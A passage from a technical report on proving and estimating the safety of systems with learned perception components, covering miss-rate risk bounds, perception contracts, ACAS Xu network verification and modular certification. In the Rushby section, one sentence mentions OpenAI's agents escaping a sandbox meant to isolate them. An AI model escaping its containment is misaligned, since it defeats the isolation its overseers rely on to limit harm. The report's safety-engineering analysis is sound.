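The formula assumes that errors are independent from one frame to the next. This may be reasonable when raindrops scatter the laser at random, but not when the stopped car itself causes the error, for example because its surface reflects badly, since that cause is still there in the next frame.

In the extreme case, the detector either sees a given car in every frame or never sees it. The probability of a dangerous sequence then equals the miss rate, about 7 per cent of approaches at the upper bounds. The original bound rises about 700 times, to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per state, although the share of missed frames is the same. If instead only one stopped car in 10,000, perhaps an unusual trailer, went unrecognised in every frame, even this much milder dependence would double the original bound.

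The count of 14 is also too high if the detector never detects the other car, because the tracker cannot retain an object it has never received. According to the case's braking figures, the car with the detector could no longer stop in time after 12 such misses from the start of the approach.

Popov and colleagues found evidence that misses do come in runs. They trained the same type of detector on recordings from Lyft and measured how long it overlooked objects. The average run lasted somewhere between a handful of frames and about 50. If misses were independent and occurred in 6.7 per cent of frames, the average run would last only 1.07 frames. The figures do not transfer directly to the stopped-car case, which involved different recordings and training, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

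In Popov and colleagues' risk model, changing the average length of these lapses made no visible difference to the number of accidents. But the model gives every overlooked hazard the same chance of causing an accident, however long it lasts, so this result does not show that runs are harmless. For the stopped car, the length of the lapse determines whether there is a crash.

Salay and colleagues' method allows a different formula for each condition. They say that typical and unusual cars need separate formulas, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They did not work out the formula for unusual cars. To use it, engineers would have to know how common unusual cars are, and these are the cars least likely to appear in the test data.

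Engineers could avoid assuming that misses in successive frames are independent by measuring whole sequences instead of single frames. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous sequences occur in fewer than one approach in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 approaches without a dangerous sequence. For the budget of one in 80 million, they would need about 240 million. The independence assumption allows Salay and colleagues to reach a small probability from about 1,500 frames. If every miss instead persisted through the whole sequence, the detector would need a miss rate of one in 80 million to meet the budget, rather than 3.8 per cent.

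### Sixty-seven crowded frames

Salay and colleagues separated crowded scenes because they expected more misses there. In fact the detector missed the car in only three of the 67 crowded frames, a slightly lower rate than in ordinary scenes. The upper bound is higher only because the sample is so small. With *m* for the measured miss rate and *N* for the number of frames, they calculated it as:

upper bound = *m* + 2.58 × √(*m*(1 − *m*) / *N*)

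For the crowded frames, this adds 6.5 percentage points to a measured rate of 4.5 per cent. Testing 1,479 crowded frames and finding the same miss rate would have made the bound on the whole pattern about one-ninth as large. The prominence of crowded scenes in the result is therefore a reason to collect more crowded frames, not evidence that crowds are dangerous.

The formula for the upper bound also assumes that the sampling error follows a bell curve. Salay and colleagues consider this acceptable for more than 30 frames, but it is a poor approximation when there are only three misses. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives an upper bound of 15.4 per cent instead of 11.0. This raises the probability of 14 misses in a crowded scene to 3.7 per cent and makes the bound on the whole pattern 16 times higher, so the choice of calculation can change the estimated crash risk by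 more than a factor of ten.

The final bound does not hold with 99 per cent confidence, even though several of its inputs do. Salay and colleagues say the whole argument needs a more systematic treatment of confidence.

### Test data and the residual

The KITTI recordings were made in Karlsruhe, a small city, in clear weather and by day. They date from 2011 and the detector from 2019, so the miss rates illustrate the method and are not evidence about current cars. Even for clear days in Karlsruhe, the test frames may not represent the scenario. They include moving cars as well as stopped ones, though Salay and colleagues say a car's motion does not affect detection in a single frame. But distance could affect it. If most test frames showed cars ten metres ahead, the measured miss rate would be too low for the start of an approach, when the stopped car is about 35 metres away.

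The case also covers only missed cars. A detector can interrupt braking by placing the stopped car in the next lane or reporting it as moving, and each of these errors would need its own calculation. Salay and colleagues suggest checking for omissions by simulating many random approaches and looking for crashes that occur without any of the listed sequences.

The residual covers crashes in scenarios that nobody has listed. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on an American catalogue of situations that lead to crashes, which accounts for 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6 per cent could serve as a starting point. But this figure is a share of crashes caused by human drivers, and automated cars can crash in other ways, as Uber's did in Tempe. It would also need converting into a probability per state before being added to the other terms.

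The stopped-car calculation leaves the residual as an unknown, so the full result is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ plus an unknown amount. Writing the residual down lets a reviewer ask who estimated it and how. The disadvantage is that the residual may be larger than the precise-looking figure it is added to.

### Adding the severity of the crash

Two of the same researchers, Czarnecki and Kuwajima, developed the method further in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023). They distinguish between error sequences by how bad a crash each could cause, and derive the sequences by working backwards from the car's behaviour through each component. Rueß and Burton also proposed this "weakest precondition" reasoning.

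The example is again a car approaching a stopped car, but the approaching car now travels at 15 m/s, starts braking gently at 1 m/s² and can brake at up to 8 m/s². If it loses less than 1.97 seconds of braking in total, it cannot hit the stopped car. If it loses up to 2.29 seconds, any collision is at no more than 5.3 m/s, in the mildest of four severity classes. Only a loss of more than 3.57 seconds can lead to a collision in the most severe class, above 10.3 m/s.

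At ten frames a second, the approach lasts up to 150 frames. A collision requires at least 19 misses, and one in the most severe class requires about 36. Developers can therefore set a loose limit on sequences of 19 misses, which could cause minor damage, and a much stricter one on sequences of 36, which could cause a death. These thresholds hold wherever in the approach the misses occur, so they do not assume that misses are independent. Czarnecki and Kuwajima would use testing to estimate the probability of each kind of sequence separately for different vehicles, roads and weather. This avoids the independence assumption only if the tests use continuous recordings of whole approaches.

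### BMW's framework

Car makers have started to use similar calculations. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system and got it approved. At Level 3, the driver may look away while the system is driving but must take over on request. BMW's system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

Werling and colleagues say that existing standards don't specify how to link component performance to the risk of the whole car. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a limit on the car's overall risk into performance targets for its components, but is vague about how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, assumes that these targets have already been derived.

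Like Salay and colleagues' method, their framework starts from a list of hazardous scenarios. For each scenario, engineers collect data on how often it occurs, how it varies and how each component performs in it. They then simulate the scenario many times with values drawn at random from these data, and estimate the risk from the results. Finally, they vary the inputs to find which affect the risk most. Because the framework estimates the risk rather than bounding it, it does not compound worst-case assumptions. However, a reviewer cannot check the estimate by hand.

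A simplified example explains why the framework measures components at all. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect her. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues assign them failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, because 1,000 encounters without a failure do not prove that a sensor never fails. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is:

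*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Engineers who tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. Knowing how the sensors work together reduces the data needed a hundredfold.

The saving again depends on independence, this time between sensors instead of frames. Suppose something makes all three sensors fail in one encounter in 10,000. The 1,000 test encounters would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no such case, but the true failure probability would be about ten times the estimate. Werling and colleagues justify assuming independence because the camera, lidar and radar work on different principles. They make this assumption only for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent failures. They also warn that their examples sacrifice some realism, so the published numbers do not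 measure how safe BMW's system is.

Developers still need to test the complete car. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, which the car supplier Continental funded, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed proposals for reducing road testing. They found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in every proposal, and none could fully replace road tests. But they also consider it unfeasible to drive highly automated cars the distance that a purely statistical test would require. A developer therefore needs both a risk calculation and road tests, which serve partly to check whether the calculated risk was about right.

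### Causal Bayesian networks

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of dependence. Engineers have traditionally combined failure probabilities in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to basic events and treats them as independent. A causal Bayesian network is more flexible. Its arrows run from causes to effects, one cause can have several effects, and each item has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Gansch and colleagues recommend having experts draw the arrows and estimating the probabilities from data.

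The main example is a car with two different sensors. Hidden or small objects cause problems for the first sensor, and dense traffic and distant objects for the second. But dense traffic also hides objects, so it can affect both sensors at once. A fault tree with independent events leaves out this connection. In the network, changing traffic from light to dense makes the combined system miss objects 9.6 times as often. The effect on the second sensor alone accounts for 82 per cent of this increase, and the effect on the first alone for 2 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent arises only because both sensors get worse together.

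The arrows also help engineers predict the effect of changing the system. In another example, a camera detector does better when objects are brightly lit, mainly because bright light is common in sunny weather, which makes detection easier. An engineer who saw only the correlation might use software to brighten every image, but this raises the miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent because, in any given weather, very bright objects are slightly harder to detect than moderately bright ones. Adjusting the images towards medium brightness instead lowers the miss rate to 5.39 per cent.

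Such a network could improve several inputs to Salay and colleagues' formula. They note that rain makes roads slippery and reduces visibility, so a scenario involving a slippery road is more likely than average to coincide with poor perception. A network can represent this with two arrows from rain. It could also represent misses that persist if engineers added a variable for the type of vehicle ahead, which stays the same throughout an approach. But the engineers would have to find enough unusual vehicles to fill in the variable's table.

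Gansch and colleagues did not use data from a real system, and they leave validation on real data to future work. Their example therefore shows that ignoring a shared cause can distort a risk estimate, but not how large the distortion is in an actual car.

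## Proving the closed loop safe under a bound on component error

Risk sums such as Salay and colleagues' depend on how often a component errs and whether its errors come in runs. Engineers can avoid both questions by setting a bound on the size of the errors instead. They state how far the component's output may be from the truth in each state of the system, then prove that the system stays safe under any sequence of errors within that bound.

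The proof has to cover the closed loop, since a car's steering, for example, determines what its camera sees next.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract gives, for each true state *x* of the system, the set *M*(*x*) of outputs that the perception component may produce there. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the real component's output is in *M*(*x*).
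- **Correctness:** the loop stays in the safe set whichever outputs in *M*(*x*) the component produces.

If both conditions hold, and the contract covers every state the system can reach, the real system is safe. The component must guarantee the contract, and the rest of the system can assume it. Widening *M*(*x*) makes conformance easier but correctness harder. Any component would conform to a contract that allowed every output, but that contract wouldn't help prove the system safe.

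Correctness depends on the controller and the physics, which engineers can write as equations, so a computer can prove it without analysing the camera or the neural network. Conformance, however, depends on how the real network responds to real images. According to *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), researchers have proved complete loops safe when the sensors deliver only a few numbers, but such proofs become intractable for images. Engineers therefore test conformance on samples instead of proving it.

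### A car in its lane

An invented example shows how the proof works. A car is *x* metres from the centre of its lane and leaves the lane at 0.5 metres on either side. At each step, its camera estimates the offset with an error *e*, and the car steers back by a fraction *k* of the estimate. Wind and bumps then move it by *d*, which is at most 0.05 metres either way:

next offset = *x* − *k*(*x* + *e*) + *d*

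Suppose the contract limits *e* to 0.3 metres either way. If *k* is between 0 and 1, the worst case is that the remaining offset, the error and the disturbance all push the car in the same direction:

largest next offset = (1 − *k*)|*x*| + 0.3*k* + 0.05

With *k* = 0.5, a car 0.4 metres from the centre can be at most 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.4 metres away at the next step. If a car starts closer to the centre, its worst-case offset rises towards 0.4 metres but never exceeds it, so the car stays in its lane.

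With *k* = 0.2, the worst offset climbs towards 0.55 metres, and a car that starts in the centre can cross the edge of the lane at the eleventh step. Both cars use the same estimator, so testing the estimator alone could not distinguish the safe car from the unsafe one. The gentler steering is unsafe here because it removes less of each disturbance before the next one arrives.

If *E* is the largest error, the worst offset settles at *E* + 0.05/*k*. To keep this within the lane, the error must satisfy:

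*E* ≤ 0.5 − 0.05/*k*

| Steering fraction *k* | Largest permitted error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 m |
| 0.2 | 0.25 m |
| 0.5 | 0.40 m |
| 1.0 | 0.45 m |

Above *k* = 1, the car steers past the centre and the formula changes. At *k* = 1.5, the permitted error is only 0.13 metres.

The proof for *k* = 0.5 holds even if the camera errs by 0.3 metres in the same direction all day. But a single error outside the limit may cause a failure. If the car is 0.4 metres from the centre and the camera errs by 0.6 metres, the car can end up at 0.55 metres. Such limits are also better suited to components that measure a distance than to detectors that may miss an object altogether, because a missed pedestrian has no reported position to compare with the true one.

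### The weakest assumption

The limit of 0.4 metres is stricter than necessary, because a car in the middle of its lane has more room for error than one at the edge. With *k* = 0.5, the car stays in its lane as long as *e* is between *x* − 0.9 and *x* + 0.9. In the centre, the camera's estimate can be off by up to 0.9 metres either way. At the right-hand edge, the estimate can be up to 1.4 metres too far to the right, but only 0.4 metres too far to the left. Any error beyond these limits would let some disturbance push the car out of its lane at the next step, so the limits cannot safely be any looser.

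Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe an algorithm that finds such limits. They call the result the weakest assumption: a perception component satisfies it if and only if the system containing that component is safe. Their case is an aircraft that taxis by camera and must not leave the taxiway. The method has three main steps:

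1. Engineers model the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states with transitions between them. They first check that the aircraft would stay on the taxiway with perfect perception, which exposes faults in the controller.
2. The algorithm adds an error state for leaving the taxiway and works backwards from it, marking every state from which no estimate could prevent the error.
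3. It removes all sequences of estimates that lead to a marked state. The sequences that remain form the assumption.

The algorithm does not examine the neural network, so engineers can run it before the network is trained and use the result as a requirement for training and testing. A perception contract, by contrast, is fitted to data from a particular component.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a finished network satisfies the assumption. They suggest a monitor that checks the network's outputs while the aircraft taxis. But the assumption relates estimates to true positions, and the aircraft uses the network because it doesn't know its true position. Unless another sensor supplies that position, the monitor has to use a stricter assumption about the estimates alone, and it will sometimes raise an alarm when the aircraft is safe. They therefore use the network's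 measured error rates to calculate how often this stricter assumption would be violated.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li and colleagues applied perception contracts to a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2,300 metres away and 120 metres up. In each camera image, a neural network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of progressively smaller boxes or abandon the landing.

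They varied the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm fits a contract to sampled images and calculates a region that contains every path the aircraft could take under that contract. If part of this region lies outside the boxes, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions in which perception is least accurate, and tries again. After 12 rounds, it had found lighting conditions for which it could prove correctness.

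The set has an irregular shape. It leaves out most dim and very bright conditions, but also some conditions of ordinary brightness where glare from the sun hides the runway. It includes some dim conditions where the sun provides enough extra light. An engineer who defined the operational design domain by brightness alone would misclassify both the glare cases and these dim ones.

To decide how many images to sample, they used a standard inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ:

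true conformance ≥ measured conformance − √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of samples. The target was conformance of at least 90 per cent, with a margin of one percentage point and δ = 0.001, which requires about 34,500 samples. The test used 40,000, and 92.4 per cent of the outputs were within the contract.

They then applied the method to a drone that flies through a series of gates in fog and poor light. Its perception was so sensitive to conditions that they lowered the conformance target to 70 per cent.

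| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that describe the state | 6 | 12 |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Simulations in the proved conditions | 30 of 30 safe | 20 of 20 safe |
| Simulations in the conditions removed | 8 of 10 unsafe | 19 of 20 unsafe |

The last two rows are good evidence that the algorithm separates safe conditions from dangerous ones, but they are not evidence that the theorem covers these flights. The theorem requires every output to be within the contract. In the 30 simulated landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 outputs met the contract, so an average of about 14 per landing did not. One landing also left the region the algorithm had calculated, although it stayed inside the boxes.

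The claim that the real perception system lands safely therefore depends partly on the 30 simulations. All 30 succeeded, but at 95 per cent confidence that result is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent. The 92.4 per cent conformance rate is also an average over positions and lighting conditions, so conformance could be much lower in the last seconds before touchdown, when the boxes are smallest.

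### Moving to a new environment

Li and colleagues warn that their guarantee is meaningful only if the conditions in use resemble those in the samples. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to measure whether they do. It uses an interval Markov model, which divides the system's possible states into tiles and gives a range for the probability of each transition instead of a single figure.

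1. In each tile, engineers record how far the perception component's estimates are from the truth. For each size of error, they calculate a range of probabilities that fits the data.
2. A program searches these ranges for the worst case and calculates a minimum probability, 1 − β, that a trip is safe.
3. Engineers collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the true error probabilities there lie within the old ranges.

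This gives a nested guarantee that the model still holds with probability 1 − γ and that, if it does, a trip is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Errors no longer have to stay within a fixed limit, because the model can include rare large errors at their estimated frequency.

They tested this on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using only noisy estimates of the target's position. The guaranteed probability of success ranged from 0.69 to 0.84, depending on where the vehicle started. These bounds are very conservative, since every trip succeeded in four batches of 1,000 trips in the original environment.

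For those four batches, the calculated probability that the model still held was between 0.65 and 0.78. The researchers then shifted the vehicle's estimates in ten other environments, where between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent of trips succeeded, and the probability was zero in all ten. The two groups are clearly separated, but the shifts were large. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those environments still fitted the model, and assessors most need help with such borderline cases.

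The validity figure of 0.78 is the median of the probabilities calculated for each tile, not the probability that the model holds everywhere. Up to half the tiles may have a lower probability, and a vehicle can crash in a single tile. Peper and colleagues chose the median because the minimum is unreliable when some tiles contain few data.

Engineers can also trade one probability against the other by changing the ranges in the first step. Wider ranges make the model more likely to hold in a new environment, but they also include worse cases, which lowers the guaranteed safety. The size of the tiles can matter even more. In a separate small test, halving their width raised the guaranteed safety from 0.036 to 0.9998. The vehicle was the same in both cases, so a low guarantee may reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous system.

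### Correcting perception while the car drives

A contract can also help a system during operation. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, posted in September 2026, Miao, Darir and Mitra use contracts in reverse to find which true states could have produced a given output, then pass the riskiest of those states to the controller.

Suppose the lane-keeping camera reports an offset of 0.1 metres to the right. With an error of up to 0.3 metres, the true offset is between 0.2 metres to the left and 0.4 metres to the right. The corrected system steers as if it were 0.4 metres to the right. This would make the unsafe car with *k* = 0.2 safe. From anywhere in the lane, its next offset would be at most 0.45 metres, but it would steer more than necessary when the camera was accurate.

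The idea was tested on simulated cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. Combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 when it had perfect information, but with real perception software it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe and caused no failures in the nine that were already safe.

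In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took an average of 2.8 per cent longer than a car with perfect information. This is a small delay, although journey time is a crude measure of unnecessary steering and braking.

Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to lack of conformance, meaning that the true state was not among those the system considered possible. They had learned this set of states from about 5,000 examples, and it contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time on data not used in training.

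The failures also depended on the controller. In the 15 bad-weather scenarios for each controller, the correction worked six times with the first, 12 with the second and all 15 with the third. All three received their information from the same perception software. Each combination has only one reported outcome, so some of the difference may be chance, but the comparison is a simulated version of the lane-keeping example, in which the steering determines how much error is tolerable.

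The safety proof behind the correction also assumes that any action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in the less risky ones. This is plausible for the distance to the car ahead, since braking for a near car is also safe for a distant one. It is less plausible for steering, where a sharp left turn saves a car at the right-hand edge of its lane but would take a car near the left-hand edge off the road.

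### Checking the ACAS Xu networks

All these methods avoid analysing the neural network itself. When a network has only a few inputs, engineers can analyse it directly, but that alone does not prove the closed loop safe. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. In an encounter with another aircraft, it advises the drone every second to turn weakly or strongly left or right, or not to turn. The original design looked up the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which researchers explored replacing with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

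In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a program that can prove statements about such networks for every input in a stated range. They checked ten properties, each on between one and 45 networks. One is that, under stated conditions, a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another is that it advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

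Seven of the ten properties held on every network for which the program finished, though for one of them it ran out of time on four networks. It ran out of time on an eighth property without reaching any result. A ninth failed on 35 networks, a failure the researchers later judged acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The tenth was checked on only one network and failed there, because the program found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the original table.

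These results concern individual pieces of advice. Katz and colleagues did not determine whether following the advice avoids collisions, and suggested combining their technique with another to find out.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop of networks and aircraft. They made the favourable assumptions that the drone has perfect sensors and follows each piece of advice at once, and that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 18.5 kilometres apart and counts as a collision if they come within about 150 metres of each other at the same altitude.

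Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the networks receive only a finite number of different inputs. It divides all possible collisions into about 1.3 million groups and works backwards from each, one second at a time, to check whether any permitted starting state leads to it. It usually found a collision in less than a minute. They then replayed the collisions without rounding to confirm that the original system was unsafe too.

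In one case, the networks advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. A network can therefore give the right advice every time and still not prevent a collision. In another case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving out of its path, but the networks turned the drone back.

The two studies do not contradict each other. Correct responses to a list of single situations don't guarantee that a sequence of responses avoids a collision, because avoiding one also depends on the drone's speed and on how early the system reacts. The networks were an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about the version of ACAS Xu that manufacturers might install.

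Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system avoids every collision under narrower conditions, when the drone flies at between 305 and 366 metres per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. It doesn't apply to the original system, which has no rounding, but designers could build the rounding into the product. Bak and Tran found a collision in the original system at 294 metres per second, just below the proved range.

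### Searching for failures by simulation

Simulation is the usual alternative to a proof. Engineers simulate many encounters and look for failures, either by choosing encounters at random or by falsification, in which a program steers the search towards dangerous ones. Both methods work with any component that can run in a simulator, including one that processes images, and each failure they find is a concrete case to study. But a search that finds no failures does not prove that the system has none.

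Bak and Tran measured how much random simulation would have missed. They simulated a batch of 1.5 million encounters, a number earlier researchers had used to assess ACAS Xu, and repeated this 100 times. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft were also approaching each other vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about seven collisions in 150 million encounters. Most batches therefore contained no collisions of this second kind, and the system would have appeared safe in such encounters.

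An engineer who relied on random simulation might also have wrongly concluded that the problem affected only slow drones. In encounters with changing altitude, the fastest drone in any simulated collision was flying at about 105 metres per second, but the backward search found a collision at 294 metres per second.

The backward search can't show how often such encounters occur in real airspace. The earlier assessment could estimate whether aircraft would collide less often with the system than without it, because it drew its encounters from a statistical model of real manoeuvres and included sensor errors. But a system can reduce collisions overall and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened, so regulators need both kinds of evidence.

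### How far each method scales

| Method | Largest case in these studies | Main obstacle to larger cases |
|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | Drone with 12 numbers describing its state | Conformance fell to about 72% |
| Interval Markov model | Two numbers describing the state | The number of tiles multiplies with each added number |
| Runtime correction | 54 simulated driving scenarios | The learned set must contain the true state |
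| Weakest assumption | Taxiing aircraft with camera | The controller and aircraft need a manageable model |
| Proof about a network alone | 300 nodes in each network | Computing time can grow exponentially with the network |
| Backward search of the loop | 45 networks, two aircraft | The networks must have few inputs |
| Simulation | Any system that runs in a simulator | Rare failures need enormous numbers of runs |

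The size of the neural network limits only the fifth method. Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. One of their ten properties took about 110 hours of computing. The other methods either run the network or leave it out, so their difficulty depends on the rest of the loop.

That difficulty grows quickly for the interval Markov model. The vehicle with the noisy target needed 24 divisions in each of two directions, or 576 tiles, and building its model took two minutes. Dividing each of the landing aircraft's six numbers the same way would produce 191 million tiles, each needing its own data. Peper and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using smaller tiles only where they matter.

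A better method can sometimes reduce the computing time. For a simplified version of ACAS Xu with fixed speeds, an earlier technique that worked forwards took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's backward search took 61 seconds on the larger networks at the same speeds, although it ran on a machine with 128 virtual processors and proved safety only for the rounded system.

Li and colleagues could calculate a drone's possible paths in 12 dimensions, which makes perception contracts look the most scalable of the proof methods. However, their proof covers only a tiny region of starting positions, and they could not make the drone's perception conform to the contract, with more than a quarter of the sampled outputs falling outside it. For systems that rely on cameras, progress therefore depends at least as much on perception components with dependable error limits as on faster proofs.

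## Supplying, reusing and updating a component

A supplier can provide useful evidence about a component even if nobody can show that the component is safe by itself. Car makers need such evidence because they buy most of their parts and can't repeat every supplier's tests for every vehicle. The supplier usually makes a conditional claim, promising that the component meets its specification in any system that satisfies certain assumptions. The buyer then has to show that its own system satisfies them.

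### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on electrical and electronic malfunctions, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". *Components taken out of context*, an article in the trade magazine Electronic Specifier, explains that component makers often did not know how a vehicle would use their parts, and that many were at first highly critical of the standard.

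The supplier fills in the missing information with assumptions. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), these include timing limits and the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a grade that sets how strictly engineers must guard against a failure. The supplier derives the part's requirements, design and tests from these assumptions, each of which it has to justify. It also provides a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, defines this manual as a description of the constraints and activities that integration requires.

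The integrator then compares each assumption with the actual vehicle. If one is false, the integrator can change the vehicle, ask for a different component, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

Suppose the supplier of the invented motorway detector offers it to a lorry maker. The supplier guarantees that the detector reports stationary vehicles up to 100 metres away, and assumes in the manual that the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and that its brakes respond within 0.3 seconds. The lorry travels at 90 km/h (25 m/s) and brakes at 4 m/s², and its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. It covers 20 metres during the 0.3 seconds for detection and the 0.5 seconds for brake response, then 78 metres while braking. Adding the two-metre gap and the five metres for errors in distance gives 105 metres, which is more than the guaranteed 100 metres.

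The lorry maker could limit the speed to 87 km/h, which brings the total just under 100 metres, or pay for a detector with a longer range. In either case, the supplier's test results may still be usable, but only if images from the higher camera in a lorry's cab resemble those in the tests.

The integrity grade can be misleading for learned components. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues from case studies that perception components can cause dangerous behaviour even when they are graded "QM", meaning that ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures for them. A learned detector can miss a car without malfunctioning, so a supplier who considers only malfunctions may leave out the most important assumptions. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, also has a clause on elements out of context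 (ISO, 2022, contents list).

### Modular certification in aviation

Aviation regulators certify whole aircraft. In 2001 John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, examined whether they could certify software components on their own. Aircraft makers wanted this because they were replacing separate computers for each function with shared ones, and they hoped to reuse the software and the arguments for its safety.

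Rushby begins *Modular Certification* (2001) by arguing that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible. His example is Concorde's tyres, which had two normal interfaces with the rest of the aircraft: they carried its weight on the runway, and they gave off heat after the crew retracted the wheels. But a disintegrating tyre could also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. No description of the normal interfaces would include this hazard, and it might not exist on another aircraft.

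He then proposes a narrower version for software that runs on shared computers in a given aircraft. For example, the engine controller and the thrust reverser rely on each other. Engineers could assess each one using assumptions about the other, then show that both sets of assumptions are true. This reasoning is circular and can lead to false conclusions, so it needs rules that computer scientists have proved sound.

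Ordinary assumptions and guarantees describe parts that work. Certification also has to cover parts that have failed, so Rushby adds abnormal assumptions and guarantees. The thrust reverser might normally use data from the engine controller, but it must also do something safe if the data stop or become corrupt. According to Rushby, the evidence for a component must establish three properties:

- **Safe function:** the component performs its function safely under every combination of faults that its specification allows for.
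- **True guarantees:** under the same faults, it delivers at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees.
- **Controlled failure:** a fault in one component does not lead to a worse fault in another.

Engineers rank faults and guarantees by severity to check the third property. A component must deliver a guarantee at level 2 or better if its internal faults are no worse than level 2 and every component it depends on delivers a guarantee at level 2 or better.

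All of this requires partitioning, which means a failed component can affect others only by sending them bad data or doing its job badly. It must not be able to overwrite their memory or block their communications. Something outside the component has to enforce this, because a failed component may not respect its limits. In later slides, *Compositional Certification*, Rushby extends the condition to malicious components. The sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped was supposed to be a partition of this kind.

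For the motorway detector, an abnormal guarantee could be that it marks its output as invalid within 0.2 seconds when mud covers the lens. Rushby's scheme also requires the supplier to specify the kinds, numbers and rates of internal faults. This is difficult for a learned component because it makes errors even when nothing has broken, and its error rate depends on the surroundings.

Rushby's report proposes the method but does not test it on a real certification. Aviation authorities have since made some reuse official. Rushby's 2003 slides, *Modular Certification Research Activities*, mention guidance the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was then preparing on reusable software components. DiCamillo (2025) names two documents that now guide work on shared aircraft computers, DO-297 and the FAA's AC 20-170.

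### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI in road vehicles, divides the work between the team that builds the "AI system" and the team responsible for the "encompassing system", the vehicle around it. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the document's requirements. The vehicle's engineers derive safety requirements and pass them to the AI team. The AI team must trace its own detailed requirements back to these and report every case in which the AI system does not meet a requirement or meets it for only some inputs. After integration, engineers check that the AI system meets the original requirements inside the vehicle.

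The duty to report limits matters because it lets the vehicle's engineers compensate for them. In Hawkins's example, a detector of stop signs in Britain meets its required score until simulated haze reaches a strength of 0.5. To use this limit, the vehicle's engineers would have to convert 0.5 into metres of visibility and decide what the car does in thicker fog.

The example also reuses its images, which come from German roads and a different camera, and starts training from a network that developers built for a self-driving lorry. Hawkins justifies using the other camera on the grounds that its resolution is identical and its performance comparable, and reusing the network on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar. The developers remove signs that don't exist in Britain, but Hawkins describes no step that adds uniquely British signs. Most signs also stand on the right of the road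 in Germany but on the left in Britain.

Starting from the lorry's network is less risky than reusing its test results, because developers retrain the network and test it against the new requirements. A poor starting point should therefore result in a poor score. But if the test images are also German, the tests cannot detect a problem that occurs only on British roads.

The requirements in the example need work too. The vehicle's engineers require the detector to find stop signs in 95 per cent of images within 80 metres, place them within 1.2 metres and stay within a limit on false reports. The AI team replaces all three requirements with a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Hawkins says that someone has to show that meeting this score satisfies all three, but does not give the calculation. As the comparison of the two motorway detectors showed, average precision can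 conceal the misses that matter most.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is law, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 is a technical document that companies choose to follow. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws, but they cover many other products and services.

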